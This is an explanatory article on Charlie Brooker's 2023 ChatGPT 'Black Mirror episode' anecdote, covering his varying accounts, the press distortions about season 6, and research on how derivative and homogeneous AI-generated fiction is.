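# Charlie Brooker's 2023 experiment asking ChatGPT for a Black Mirror episode

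## What Brooker asked ChatGPT, and when

In June 2023 Charlie Brooker, the British writer who created the famous television series about technology *Black Mirror*, told the film magazine Empire that he had typed "generate Black Mirror episode" into the chatbot ChatGPT. He got back something that "at first glance, reads plausibly, but on second glance, is shit". The remark spread widely. Screenwriters in the United States were on strike, partly over the use of AI, and Brooker was saying that ChatGPT could not do his job. Headlines soon claimed he had used ChatGPT to write an episode, which he denied within days.

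*Black Mirror* is an anthology series that tells a separate story in each episode, usually about people who come to harm through near-future technology. It began on Channel 4 in Britain in 2011, and new episodes have appeared on Netflix since 2016. Brooker has written most of the episodes, alone or with a co-writer, and has often objected to descriptions of the series as a warning against technology. He made most of his remarks about ChatGPT while promoting season 6, which Netflix released on 15 June 2023.

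OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. OpenAI (2022) said it had adapted the first version from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, partly by training it on human trainers' rankings of alternative answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that the chatbot turned down questions about current topics because it then had no internet access.

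### Six accounts of the test

Brooker told the story at least six times in 2023. Shortly after the Empire piece, he repeated it for The Irish Times' *Charlie Brooker on hitting the reset button in the new Black Mirror*. He told it again two days before the season's release in an interview for the magazine Dazed, written up in Chen's (2023) *Charlie Brooker on Black Mirror and the 'powerful advantages' of AI*. *Charlie Brooker Speaks Out on Generative AI*, by the trade journalist Pennington (2023), quotes two further versions, one from GQ and one from a conversation with Katie Razzall, the BBC's culture editor. Those two are second-hand, and Pennington's attributions need some care because he credits the Empire quotation to The Hollywood Reporter. The last version comes from Brooker's keynote interview at SXSW Sydney, a technology and arts festival, on 18 October 2023, which a reporter from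 the lifestyle site DMARGE attended.

| Account | The request, in Brooker's words | First reaction | Verdict | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire, June 2023 | "generate Black Mirror episode" | "reads plausibly" | "shit"; no original thought | Mike Yarwood |
| GQ, quoted by Pennington, June 2023 | "come up with a Black Mirror episode" | none quoted | "too generic and dull" | none quoted |
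| The Irish Times, June 2023 | "Tell me a Black Mirror story" | looks more sophisticated than it is | good at generic text, no original ideas | none quoted |
| Dazed, by Chen, June 2023 | "come up with a Black Mirror story idea" | none quoted | derivative; could not tell jokes | none quoted |
| BBC, quoted by Pennington, June 2023 | "come up with a Black Mirror storyline" | "sudden spike of dread" | "very derivative" | Rory Bremner |
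| SXSW Sydney, in DMARGE, October 2023 | "give me an outline for a Black Mirror story" | "cold spike of fear, like animal terror" | "boring", "so derivative" | two children under one overcoat |

In every version of the story, Brooker asked for something in the style of Black Mirror and found the result unoriginal. When he explained why, he always said much the same thing, that ChatGPT had taken in what people had already written and recombined it. He told Empire that it had looked up the synopses of old episodes and mushed them together. In Sydney, according to DMARGE, he guessed that the descriptions came from Wikipedia and similar pages, and complained that ChatGPT was "vomiting that back at me".

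The two impressionists make the same point. Mike Yarwood was a star of British television in the 1970s and Rory Bremner came to fame after him, both of them by imitating public figures. A good impression is recognisable at once, but the impressionist needs somebody else to have been that person first. The Australian audience got a different image, of two children balanced under a large overcoat and trying to get into a film for adults. (There are three children, in a trench coat, in The Latch's *Charlie Brooker's Ideas About the Future of AI*, from an interview he gave during the festival.)

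Brooker told both Empire and The Irish Times what he had typed, but the two prompts share only the words "Black Mirror". He may have tried several prompts, but more probably he was paraphrasing from memory and the reporters put quotation marks around the paraphrase. Outlets also quoted the same speech differently. Winter Is Coming's *Black Mirror creator Charlie Brooker isn't afraid of "boring" AI* (2023) has "Go give me an outline", while DMARGE has "Go on give me an outline".

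Brooker described the test to Chen as a request for a story idea, and in Sydney he said, "I didn't get it to write the script." The prompt that Empire printed does ask for an episode, so people had some reason to think he meant a whole one. A script sets out every scene and line of dialogue, while an outline summarises the plot in a page or so. None of the six versions mentions a scene or a line of dialogue that ChatGPT wrote for *Black Mirror*, so Brooker's verdict concerns the chatbot's ability to invent a plot in outline. He also told Chen that he had asked for a description of an onion in the style of Philomena Cunk, the ill-informed television presenter of his mock documentaries, and had found that ChatGPT could not do jokes.

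A larger difference is that the Empire quotation doesn't mention fear. Pennington quotes Brooker telling Razzall that he looked at the text and thought he was out of a job. In Sydney, Brooker said the first couple of sentences made him want to jump out of the window before he had seen the rest, but that he grew bored as he read on. He spoke to Razzall in June, so he did not invent the fear for the festival, although his account of it may well have become more dramatic in front of a large crowd.

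The Empire quotation leaves out Brooker's initial fear, which affects what the anecdote can support. In that version, he looks twice at ChatGPT's work and dismisses it. In the fuller account, he believed for a few sentences that ChatGPT had replaced him, and he had to read further to change his mind. Few people are better qualified to recognise a derivative *Black Mirror* plot. A less patient commissioning editor, or a viewer who had seen only a few episodes, might have stopped reading while it still looked convincing.

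The Empire quotation also lacks the qualifications Brooker attached elsewhere, which show he knew he was judging ChatGPT as it was at the time. He told Razzall that imitation was all ChatGPT could do "for now". He told GQ that the art such systems produced had a generic quality but would be "undeniably perfect in five years", though he doubted that it would ever replace the human experience. The Irish Times reported that he hoped, with fingers crossed, that ChatGPT would never replace human writers. In October he told Johnson, in *Talking Black Mirror and AI with Charlie Brooker at SXSW Sydney*, that the systems did not generate original material "yet". He told The Latch that he would like to believe in some human alchemy beyond the reach of software, "but I could well be wrong". His opinion of the work itself had hardly changed, and that month he called AI's creative output "fairly bland"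 in Coup De Main's *'Black Mirror' creator Charlie Brooker on the rise of AI and disinformation*.

He also saw some use for it. In the season's production notes, which Pennington quotes, he compared its eventual value to a writer with that of an autofill tool in Photoshop. He added that for now its inventions looked imaginative only "to people with no imagination of their own". In Australia he suggested using it as a conversational Google, to find out, for example, what a Victorian chimney sweep might have had for breakfast.

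### What is not on record

Brooker has not published the text that ChatGPT gave him. He described its general character and his reaction to it, but no account contains a title, premise or plot point from it, so nobody else can check whether it combined parts of old episodes, or which ones.

The date of the test is also unknown. It took place between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the Empire interview about six months later. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at first, but from March 2023 paying subscribers could choose GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, and Brooker has not said which he used. He told Empire that the test was the first thing he did with ChatGPT, and told The Irish Times and the Sydney audience that it was one of the first, so an early date and the older model seem more likely.

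He also did not say how many times he tried or whether he followed up. His remark to Empire about digging "a bit more deeply" could mean that he asked ChatGPT further questions, or only that he reread the answer. These details matter with any chatbot, but particularly with this one. OpenAI warned at the launch that rewording a prompt slightly, or entering the same one again, could change the answer. It also acknowledged that the model usually guessed what a user wanted when it should ideally have asked.

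Brooker's four-word prompt did not specify a length, a setting, a theme, or whether he wanted a typical episode or one that broke with the series. He complained in Sydney that ChatGPT had told him what it thought a *Black Mirror* idea was instead of coming up with a new one. But a typical idea is a reasonable response to a request for "a Black Mirror story". A human writer would have known that Brooker did not need a typical idea, but as far as anyone knows, he did not tell ChatGPT who he was. His test cannot show whether a more detailed prompt would have produced a better story.

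### Whether the test changed season 6

Season 6 departs further from the show's usual pattern than any earlier season. Three of its five stories take place in the past, and "Demon 79", about a shop assistant who must kill three people to prevent the apocalypse, is supernatural horror. Some coverage partly credited ChatGPT for the change.

The idea that the experiment taught Brooker what to avoid goes back to Empire, which followed his verdict with the comment that "the tech was actually teaching him what not to do in the future". It then quoted Brooker, who said he had been aware of having written many episodes in which somebody exclaims "Oh, I was inside a computer the whole time!", and so had decided to "chuck out any sense of what I think a Black Mirror episode is". He called this a "nice, cold glass of water in the face". Looper's *How AI Influenced The Creator's New Direction For Season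 6* made the stronger claim that Brooker tried ChatGPT while writing the new episodes and that the result made him realise he was in a rut. By August the claim had reached the University of Calgary's website, where the media scholar Julia Chan said in *Netflix series Black Mirror reflects a society tussling with tech's promise* (2023) that the chatbot's attempt "showed him where he was repeating himself on technology".

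The dates rule this out, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Brooker wrote the season towards the end of the pandemic, according to The Irish Times, and filming was under way by the middle of 2022. Moore pieced the shoot together from local reports and the actors' own remarks in *'Black Mirror' Season 6*, a running summary for What's on Netflix. Zazie Beetz finished her part in "Mazey Day" in June, and a crew filmed Aaron Paul's episode, "Beyond the Sea", in the English town of Rye in July. Inquirer Entertainment's *'Black Mirror' reveals cast for season 6, begins production* (2022) confirmed on 15 July that production had started. In September a writer for Netflix's publicity site watched the actors at work on "Joan Is Awful", the episode about a streaming service that uses AI to dramatise a woman's life (Netflix Tudum, *How 'Black Mirror' Made an 'Existential Nightmare'*,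 2023). Brooker told the PA news agency that they had wrapped it "last October, something like that" (Roberts and Dunn, *Charlie Brooker says AI in Black Mirror could be used in 'terrifying way'*).

Brooker told both Chen and The Irish Times that the whole season had finished shooting before then. There is no firm filming date for "Loch Henry" or "Demon 79", but the order of writing helps date their scripts. Brooker explained in GamesRadar+'s *Charlie Brooker doesn't want Black Mirror to be known...* that Netflix presents the episodes in the reverse of the order in which he wrote them, with "Demon 79" written first and "Joan Is Awful" last. If "Joan Is Awful" was being filmed in September 2022, all five scripts existed at least two months before anyone other than OpenAI's testers could have used ChatGPT.

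The order in which the episodes were written is also evidence against the claim that ChatGPT influenced the season. Brooker started with "Demon 79", the episode with the least technology, and said in Den of Geek's *Why Black Mirror Season 6 Feels Like an Entirely New Show* that the series "got more Black Mirror as it went along". He had begun the episode as the start of a companion series called Red Mirror, found it refreshing to work without the usual rules, and carried that freedom into the other four scripts, which fully explains the change without ChatGPT.

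He gave consistent reasons in several other interviews. In *Getting darker* (Winfield, 2023), he said that when he first sat down to season 6, he worried that the series had become predictable to its audience and to himself. In Netflix Tudum's *Black Mirror Season 6 Reinvents Itself* (2024), he said that he "began this season by deliberately upending some of my own core assumptions". He complained to Den of Geek that television had filled up with imitations in which weeping people surrounded by screens discover that they live in a computer. This is nearly the joke he made to Empire, but without any mention of a chatbot.

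All of those remarks date from after ChatGPT's release, and a writer can later remember his motives as clearer than they were. But Brooker was already promising a season in which viewers would not know what was going to happen when he spoke to Netflix Tudum during a break from filming in September 2022, before its release. In the same article, he explained that so many shows now did what *Black Mirror* had done that "we've got to slightly zig away from the zag".

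Brooker told Netflix Tudum that the idea for "Joan Is Awful" came to him while he and his wife were watching *The Dropout*, a drama about the disgraced entrepreneur Elizabeth Holmes, and wondering how Holmes would feel if she saw it. Pennington gives a different origin, writing that Brooker "had already toyed with Generative AI" by the time ChatGPT appeared and that the episode grew out of his experiments. Language models existed before ChatGPT, so he could have used an earlier one. But every experiment Pennington goes on to quote either names ChatGPT or matches the ChatGPT story told elsewhere.

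So the test cannot have shaped the scripts of season 6. A weaker reading of the Empire interview fits the dates. Brooker had noticed his fondness for the "inside a computer" ending before he wrote the season, and had already acted on it. Some months later ChatGPT produced what he took to be a blend of his old plots, and he recognised in it the habit he had just tried to break. In the printed quotation, the glass of water could refer to either that recognition or his decision to break his own rules. Empire's phrase about what not to do "in the future" could in principle apply to season 7, which followed in April 2025, but Brooker does not say in any of his 2023 accounts that he planned to write differently because of what ChatGPT had produced.

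## How the press reported it

Empire published Brooker's remark online on Tuesday 6 June 2023, two days before the issue with the full interview went on sale. By that evening TheWrap had published *'Black Mirror' Creator Says ChatGPT Wrote a 'S—' Episode* and BGR had published *Here's what happened when the Black Mirror creator used ChatGPT*. Many other sites followed over the next few days. Most of the coverage relied on the same few sentences in Empire's short preview.

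In those sentences, Brooker said that he had "toyed around" with ChatGPT and described what he had typed and what he thought of the answer. He did not say when he had done it or whether he had any use for the result, and he never mentioned a script. Other writers supplied these details themselves, usually in a way that made the story bigger.

### What the headlines changed

Most outlets reported that ChatGPT had written an episode, or that Brooker had asked it to. Government Technology's *Did ChatGPT write an episode of 'Black Mirror'?* answered, "Yes, but it's not one we'll ever see." According to /Film's *Black Mirror's Creator Had ChatGPT Write An Episode (And It Was Awful)*, Brooker wanted "an entire episode". The prompt partly justified the word "episode", but gave less support for "script". Boing Boing (2023) described the result as a "seemingly plausible script", InsideHook reported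 that ChatGPT could not produce a usable one, and The Daily Beast's *'Black Mirror' Creator Used ChatGPT To Write An Episode* said Brooker had proved "how much AI-written scripts really suck".

A journalist tried the prompt for Tom's Guide's *Black Mirror creator asked ChatGPT to write an episode*, using the words that Empire had printed. ChatGPT produced a synopsis in six short paragraphs, with no scenes or dialogue. The story, "Digital Divide", is about a young woman called Mia who lives among people with augmented-reality implants. She installs a software update, loses herself in a simulated paradise, discovers that a technology company is using the update to manipulate people for profit, and joins a group of rebels. The journalist thought the story took its ideas wholesale from earlier episodes, and named "Nosedive", in which people rate one another, and "Striking Vipers", about a virtual-reality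 game. This was a single attempt in June 2023, and Brooker may have used a different version of ChatGPT, but it shows that his prompt could produce a fairly stale outline.

Some outlets also made the experiment sound more businesslike than Brooker's own phrase, "toyed around". Taylor (2023), in the Fortune article *'Black Mirror' creator Charlie Brooker says he tried to get ChatGPT*, introduced him as a disappointed user who had "tried to enlist the technology to assist him with his work". A few paragraphs later, Taylor wrote that Brooker had toyed with it like millions of others, which is closer to what Brooker said. HuffPost UK wrote that he had tried to "lean on" ChatGPT for an episode. BGR added that he had "obviously" decided not to use the result, which wrongly implies that he had considered using it.

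The most serious error concerned when Brooker ran the test. Gizmodo's *Black Mirror Creator Says He Used ChatGPT to Write an Episode* put it "ahead of the show's sixth season", which is vague but true. Slashdot's *Black Mirror Creator Says He Used ChatGPT To Write An Episode*, a summary of Gizmodo's article for a technology discussion site, changed this to an episode "for the show's sixth season". InsideHook and Looper both said Brooker tried the chatbot while he was writing the season, and InsideHook concluded that "we have ChatGPT to thank" for the new episodes. DesignTAXI's *'Black Mirror' Creator Got ChatGPT To Write An Episode* said AI played a "tiny part" in making season 6 and expressed astonishment that Brooker had thrown its contribution away.

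TheWrap and The A.V. Club's *Surely the ultimate Black Mirror move* wrote that the test had shown Brooker which habits to avoid in season 6. That can't be right, because filming had finished before ChatGPT came out. The writers had reason to suspect this, since the season was due in nine days and the chatbot was only six months old. BroBible did notice, and told its readers that the season was in production long before ChatGPT became famous. Empire had encouraged the mistake with its comment about "what not to do in the future", from which the other two outlets dropped "in the future".

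The PA news agency published the plainest version, *Charlie Brooker says he tried using ChatGPT* (Bedigan, 2023), which quoted the remark at some length and left out the supposed effect on the season. The Irish site BreakingNews.ie and the Jersey Evening Post (2023) both ran the agency's text. BGR's article was more careful than its headline, describing the request as one for "an episode storyline", which is nearly what Brooker later said he had asked for.

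### Brooker's reply

Brooker was giving interviews all that week, so the story soon came up again. In a WIRED interview, *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker Wants to Break the Content Machine*, Katwala (2023) said Brooker "had ChatGPT write a Black Mirror episode". In the published exchange, Brooker does not dispute this and goes straight on to discuss what film and television executives might do with such a tool. On the same day, 14 June, The Irish Times quoted him as saying that his remark "didn't get misquoted so much as taken out of context".

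Brooker was angrier when he spoke to Chen, whose article for Dazed came out two days later. He complained that a fun interview with Empire had somehow become "he used ChatGPT to write an episode", and added, "That didn't happen!" He blamed the "parasitic, little summations" that followed the interview, not the interview itself, and predicted that anyone who disliked a new episode would say he should have stuck with ChatGPT's version. He said ChatGPT could have produced many of the rewrites itself. He had already told The Irish Times that the chatbot could imitate a neutral news report but could not go out and report anything.

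Chen told Brooker that 99 per cent of the recent Google results for "Charlie Brooker interview" were articles about the ChatGPT quotation. This was Chen's impression from preparing for the interview, and the article includes no count to support the figure.

Brooker's complaint is fair about season 6 but less fair about the word "episode", which was in the prompt he quoted to Empire. He was also generous to Empire, whose own commentary was the first to link the test to his change of approach.

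Despite his denials, Fortune, Gizmodo, The A.V. Club, TheWrap, Looper and Government Technology had not added corrections to their existing articles by the middle of 2026. Editors may have seen nothing to correct, since the quotation itself was accurate.

New articles also repeated the claim, sometimes next to the evidence against it. The Independent's *Black Mirror creator Charlie Brooker takes aim at Rishi Sunak*, published just after the season's release, said that he had "admitted" using ChatGPT to see if it could write an episode. Further down, it quoted him telling the trade paper Variety that his own work "was written and wrapped before ChatGPT and stuff like that launched". In an article of 27 June, Pennington promised to explain how Brooker "played with AI to create the latest series", then stated in the next sentence that shooting had wrapped before ChatGPT's launch. In August,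 the media scholar Julia Chan suggested on the University of Calgary's website that the test "might have been part of the pivot towards a different tone". The test came too late to have had any effect. Chan was more cautious than InsideHook, but she questioned only how much it had mattered.

### Why it spread

The strike gave editors a reason to run the story. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, had called about 11,500 members out on strike on 2 May. Its main dispute with the studios was over payments from streaming, but it also wanted limits on AI. The Daily Beast explained that these included a ban on using AI to generate source material or rewrite scripts, and that the studios had offered annual meetings about technology instead. Brooker had tried the chatbot on his own show and sworn about it in a film magazine. TheWrap listed the article on its *WGA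 strike* page.

The season's release on 15 June also helped. Entertainment sites were already looking for *Black Mirror* stories, and several ended theirs with the cast list or Netflix's episode descriptions. The irony of a chatbot trying to write a series about technology going wrong helped too, and TooFab (2023) called it "about as meta as it gets".

### What commentators made of it

Many journalists treated the test as good news for screenwriters. Government Technology said they could "rest easy", at least for now, and BGR said they need not worry much in the short term. The Mary Sue's *'Black Mirror' Creator Had ChatGPT Write an Episode* went further, arguing that the test showed AI could not adequately replace human workers.

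That conclusion holds only if a chatbot has to write as well as a person before it can cost that person money. /Film quoted Greg Iwinski, a member of the WGA's eastern branch, who expected the danger to come from bosses who "don't care" about quality. Brooker similarly told Katwala that executives might use ChatGPT to generate a list of bad ideas, claim ownership of them, and hire writers cheaply to make them work. He gave Chen the invented example of Crab-Man, a superhero bitten by an angry radioactive crab, whose script would still need a human writer. Pennington quotes him saying that this writer would not be paid as much. The headlines about his verdict didn't mention his concern that poor output could hurt writers, who would be paid less to repair it.

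The A.V. Club joked that Brooker should have filmed the bad episode, because a terrible story written by technology would be the clearest case against it. It then sketched an episode in which a computer announces that it has replaced somebody's family with computers, and conceded that Brooker was perhaps right not to bother.

Other outlets saw ChatGPT as a useful way to spot clichés. Government Technology called its answer "constructive criticism", and The Mary Sue called it an illustration of how not to write an episode. The evidence that it helped Brooker in this way is weak, because it depends on how Empire joined two quotations. The idea is still sensible enough, since a writer who got "Digital Divide" from a chatbot could use it as a list of things to avoid.

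Readers were harder on the test than the journalists were. One Slashdot commenter mocked Brooker for giving up after a single prompt. Another thought that naming the series in such a short request had caused the mixture of old plots, and recommended first asking for a story about a near-future technology that seems helpful but turns out to be harmful, and only then asking for it in the style of *Black Mirror*. A third pointed to *South Park*, which had used some of ChatGPT's writing in an episode about ChatGPT, and credited its makers with knowing which parts to keep. These are reasonable objections to the method, but nobody in the thread supported them by producing a good *Black Mirror* plot.

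One reader tried to get an original story from ChatGPT by asking for one in which an ant destroys the world, and judged the plot "reasonably novel" after finding nothing similar on Google. Another reader replied by asking about *Them!*, a 1950s film about giant ants. Brooker knew every *Black Mirror* plot, but a reader without that sort of knowledge can easily mistake an old idea for a new one. However, a commenter under Boing Boing's *'Black Mirror' episode written by AI was 'shit,' says creator Charlie Brooker* complained that *Black Mirror* itself was only *The Twilight Zone* with the internet and mobile phones.

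### The second round in October

Brooker told the story again at SXSW Sydney on 18 October, and other sites picked it up, mostly from The Guardian's report. This time the headlines used "boring" and "derivative". The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror creator doesn't fear AI because it's "boring," "derivative"* used both words, while Uproxx's *'Black Mirror' Creator Charlie Brooker Says AI Is 'Boring'* and Winter Is Coming's headline used only "boring". Uproxx at least recognised that he was elaborating on an anecdote from earlier in the year.

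Brooker had used both words about one outline, but the headlines applied them to AI in general. The claim that he was not afraid is stranger, because he had just described feeling "animal terror" as the text appeared. DMARGE's reporter, who was in the room, also heard him say that he worried about AI as a writer.

DMARGE printed Brooker's statement that he had not asked for a script. The other sites left it out, and the idea that ChatGPT had written a script reappeared. JoBlo (2023) wrote that he had used ChatGPT "to write an AI episode", then quoted him asking for an outline. mxdwn described him reading a script and being impressed at first, and added that he had previously "messed around with the show's sixth season and AI". Giant Freakin Robot's *Black Mirror Creator Uses AI To Write Episode* merged the two rounds of coverage and placed his June verdict at "an SXSW panel back in June",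 four months before the festival took place.

The A.V. Club said in June that this kind of AI could not create anything new. By October it was less comfortable with the joke. It still called AI a plagiarism machine, but noted that Netflix had advertised a six-figure job for an AI product manager during the strikes, and suggested Brooker consider that the technology "might get better sooner rather than later".

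## What studies of AI fiction say about the verdict

Brooker made three claims about ChatGPT. He said the outline it gave him was a mixture of old *Black Mirror* episodes, and he thought its writing was derivative in general. In the season's production notes, which Pennington quotes, he went further and wrote that it "has no genuinely original ideas of its own", because it could not let its mind wander as a relaxed writer can.

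Brooker's test supports some parts of his verdict better than others. He never published the outline, so the claim that it repeated his own episodes rests on his word. One answer to a four-word prompt is very little evidence about ChatGPT's fiction in general. Judging that would require collecting many stories and comparing them with what people write from the same prompts. A single good outline might disprove the claim that a chatbot is incapable of an original idea, but no number of dull ones could prove it.

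### How a chatbot answers a short prompt

When a user types "generate Black Mirror episode", the software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, with some randomness that favours the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An outline of 300 words takes roughly 400 rounds. In early 2023 ChatGPT did not write out a plan before answering, so the plot took shape as the words appeared. Once the text contained a young woman and a new gadget, the events that usually follow in such stories became more probable.

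The probabilities come from training, during which the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. The finished model has no stored pages to consult, and OpenAI did not offer web browsing to paying subscribers in general until May 2023, as a trial feature. Brooker's idea that ChatGPT had looked up old synopses is therefore probably wrong. His later guess, that it had "hoovered up" descriptions of the episodes, was closer. The training data almost certainly included such descriptions many times over, and the model had learned from them what a *Black Mirror* plot tends to contain. Models can also repeat passages that occur often in their training data, so the outline may have copied particular episodes or only followed their general pattern.

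A short prompt tends to produce a typical story because nothing in the prompt rules one out. Preference tuning, further training that makes a model more likely to give the answers human raters liked, can strengthen this tendency. In an invented example, suppose an untuned model would end a *Black Mirror* story with one of three twists, some more likely than others, and raters think all three are equally good. If tuning squares each twist's probability and rescales the results to add up to one, the most common twist becomes even more likely.

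| Twist (invented example) | Before tuning | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heroine is inside a simulation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| The company is spying on her | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| She designed the device and has forgotten | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The simulation twist now appears about two times in three, up from one in two. If tuning raised the probabilities to the fourth power, it would appear 87 per cent of the time.

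The arithmetic follows *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. The paper treats a rater's score for an answer as its real usefulness plus a bias, α, multiplied by the logarithm of the answer's probability before tuning. Tuning pushes the language model towards high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its original behaviour. Among equally useful answers, this raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β, so the probabilities are squared when α equals β.

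A test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, and α, the size of the bias, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure predictability. The raters were judging correctness and helpfulness, so the size of the bias in fiction is less certain.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the sameness comes from preference tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that found a major loss of variety at an earlier stage, when a model learns from example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which that stage preserved variety and preference tuning removed it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' output is more varied than the human writing it should match.

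### How alike the stories are

Most of the research measures homogeneity, or how much many outputs resemble one another. Brooker's complaint is slightly different, since a derivative story resembles someone else's earlier work. But a model that keeps producing the same plot is at least not inventing a new one each time.

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) collected 293 short stories from writers who either worked alone or could ask GPT-4 for one or five opening ideas. Readers rated the assisted stories higher on average, but those stories were more alike.

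Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) came closer to Brooker's case in *Echoes in AI*, because half of their material was television. They first had GPT-4 finish a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. In Kafka's version, a lost man asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's endings resembled Kafka's. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

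For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the language models GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 the first two sentences of 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023, along with 50 story prompts from Reddit. They cut the resulting stories into short segments, generated 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the plot, and counted how often similar events appeared in them. Events from the models' stories recurred often, even when the other model wrote the continuation, while events from the human originals rarely did. Xu and colleagues suggested that a model's story can seem new to a reader who has seen few such stories and banal to one who has seen many, which fits Brooker's change of mind as he read on.

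However, they compared the human stories only with continuations by models, so their figures don't show how often 20 people would have repeated one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, made that comparison. They took 44 prompts from Reddit and pairs of stories that people posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote stories from the same prompts. The researchers then used an automated method, which agreed with human judges 82 per cent of the time, to determine which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third.

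When a person had written the third story, the method chose another person's story over a model's only 30.8 per cent of the time. When a leading model had written it, the method usually chose that model's other story 80 to 90 per cent of the time. One person writing twice might also repeat himself, so comparing a single model with many people is a little unfair. But the models' stories also resembled other models' stories far more than they resembled human ones. The leading models seem to produce a sort of average story that has something in common with most people's attempts, which would explain why a single one reads plausibly.

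The best-known study of homogeneity, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), is more disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, only some for fiction, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

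Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested 15 other models and got almost the same average similarity within each model, 0.805. But they found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas are quite different. Pairs above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. Neither team knew how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most came from language models.

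The two largest studies of fiction from 2026 support Brooker's general claim, though one casts doubt on his explanation. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. The models over-explained their themes and preferred tidy, single-thread plots, whereas people used more flashbacks and left their heroes' choices more morally ambiguous. A classifier given only choices like these, and no information about style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling the two groups apart. On a scale of how unusual each story's combination of choices was, which doesn't measure quality, people averaged 0.71 and the models 0.49.

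In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used prompts even barer than Brooker's. They collected 20,000 stories by sending variations on "Write a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo, a model with public training data. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words like these appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories.

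Lighthouses are more common in these stories than they would be if models simply mixed together whatever they had read most often. The name Elias is about 900 times as common in them as in recent English novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of OLMo's training and found that only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, towards the blandest examples available. A story can be predictable without being a blend of famous ones. Brooker may still have been right about his own outline, because a prompt that names *Black Mirror* gives a model more to imitate.

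Some readers objected that Brooker should have written a better prompt. That would probably have got him a less obvious outline, but not necessarily a good one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for five answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human raters saw a smaller change in the stories, from 2.74 to 3.06 on a four-point scale of dissimilarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided the obvious, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers they could classify to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling a model what to avoid, or increasing the randomness, did little for plots.

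### Good imitations

Brooker also called the outline "shit", and studies of quality give that judgement less support than "derivative" has. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared graduates of leading American writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The graduates and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. 28 trained writers and 516 general readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

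With ordinary prompting, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The general readers preferred the AI's writing but saw no difference in how well the two captured the author's style. The researchers then took 30 of the authors and further trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each one's complete works. This time both groups preferred the AI. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a trained writer had a 58 per cent chance of choosing the AI for quality and a 74 per cent chance for style. For a general reader, the chances were 70 and 80 per cent. Training a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, although turning that text into a coherent book would take further human work.

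Brooker's comparison of ChatGPT to an impressionist holds up well, except that trained writers preferred these imitations to work by their peers. However, the passages were short, and the instructions specified what should happen in them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues were testing prose rather than the plotting Brooker had complained about.

The evidence on scripts is thinner. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 and Qwen-Max continued existing screenplays. Both scored poorly on ending the story, but a language model gave the scores, and no screenwriters had yet done a blind assessment.

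### Whether a chatbot can have an original idea

Brooker wrote in the production notes that the best ideas come when the mind "wanders into a room it hadn't planned on entering". That is how he gets ideas, but there may be other ways. The way a language model works doesn't rule out a surprising story. In the invented example, the least likely twist still turns up about one time in ten, though it is difficult to find an unlikely twist that is also good.

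Xu and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's fiction less predictable by having it write a story piece by piece, generating 100 candidates for each piece and keeping the one that other continuations repeated least. By their usual measure, the story was as unpredictable as a human one, but by a more sensitive version of the measure, it was still much more predictable. The method also took 2,000 times as many calls to the model as writing the story in one go, and they tried it on only one story.

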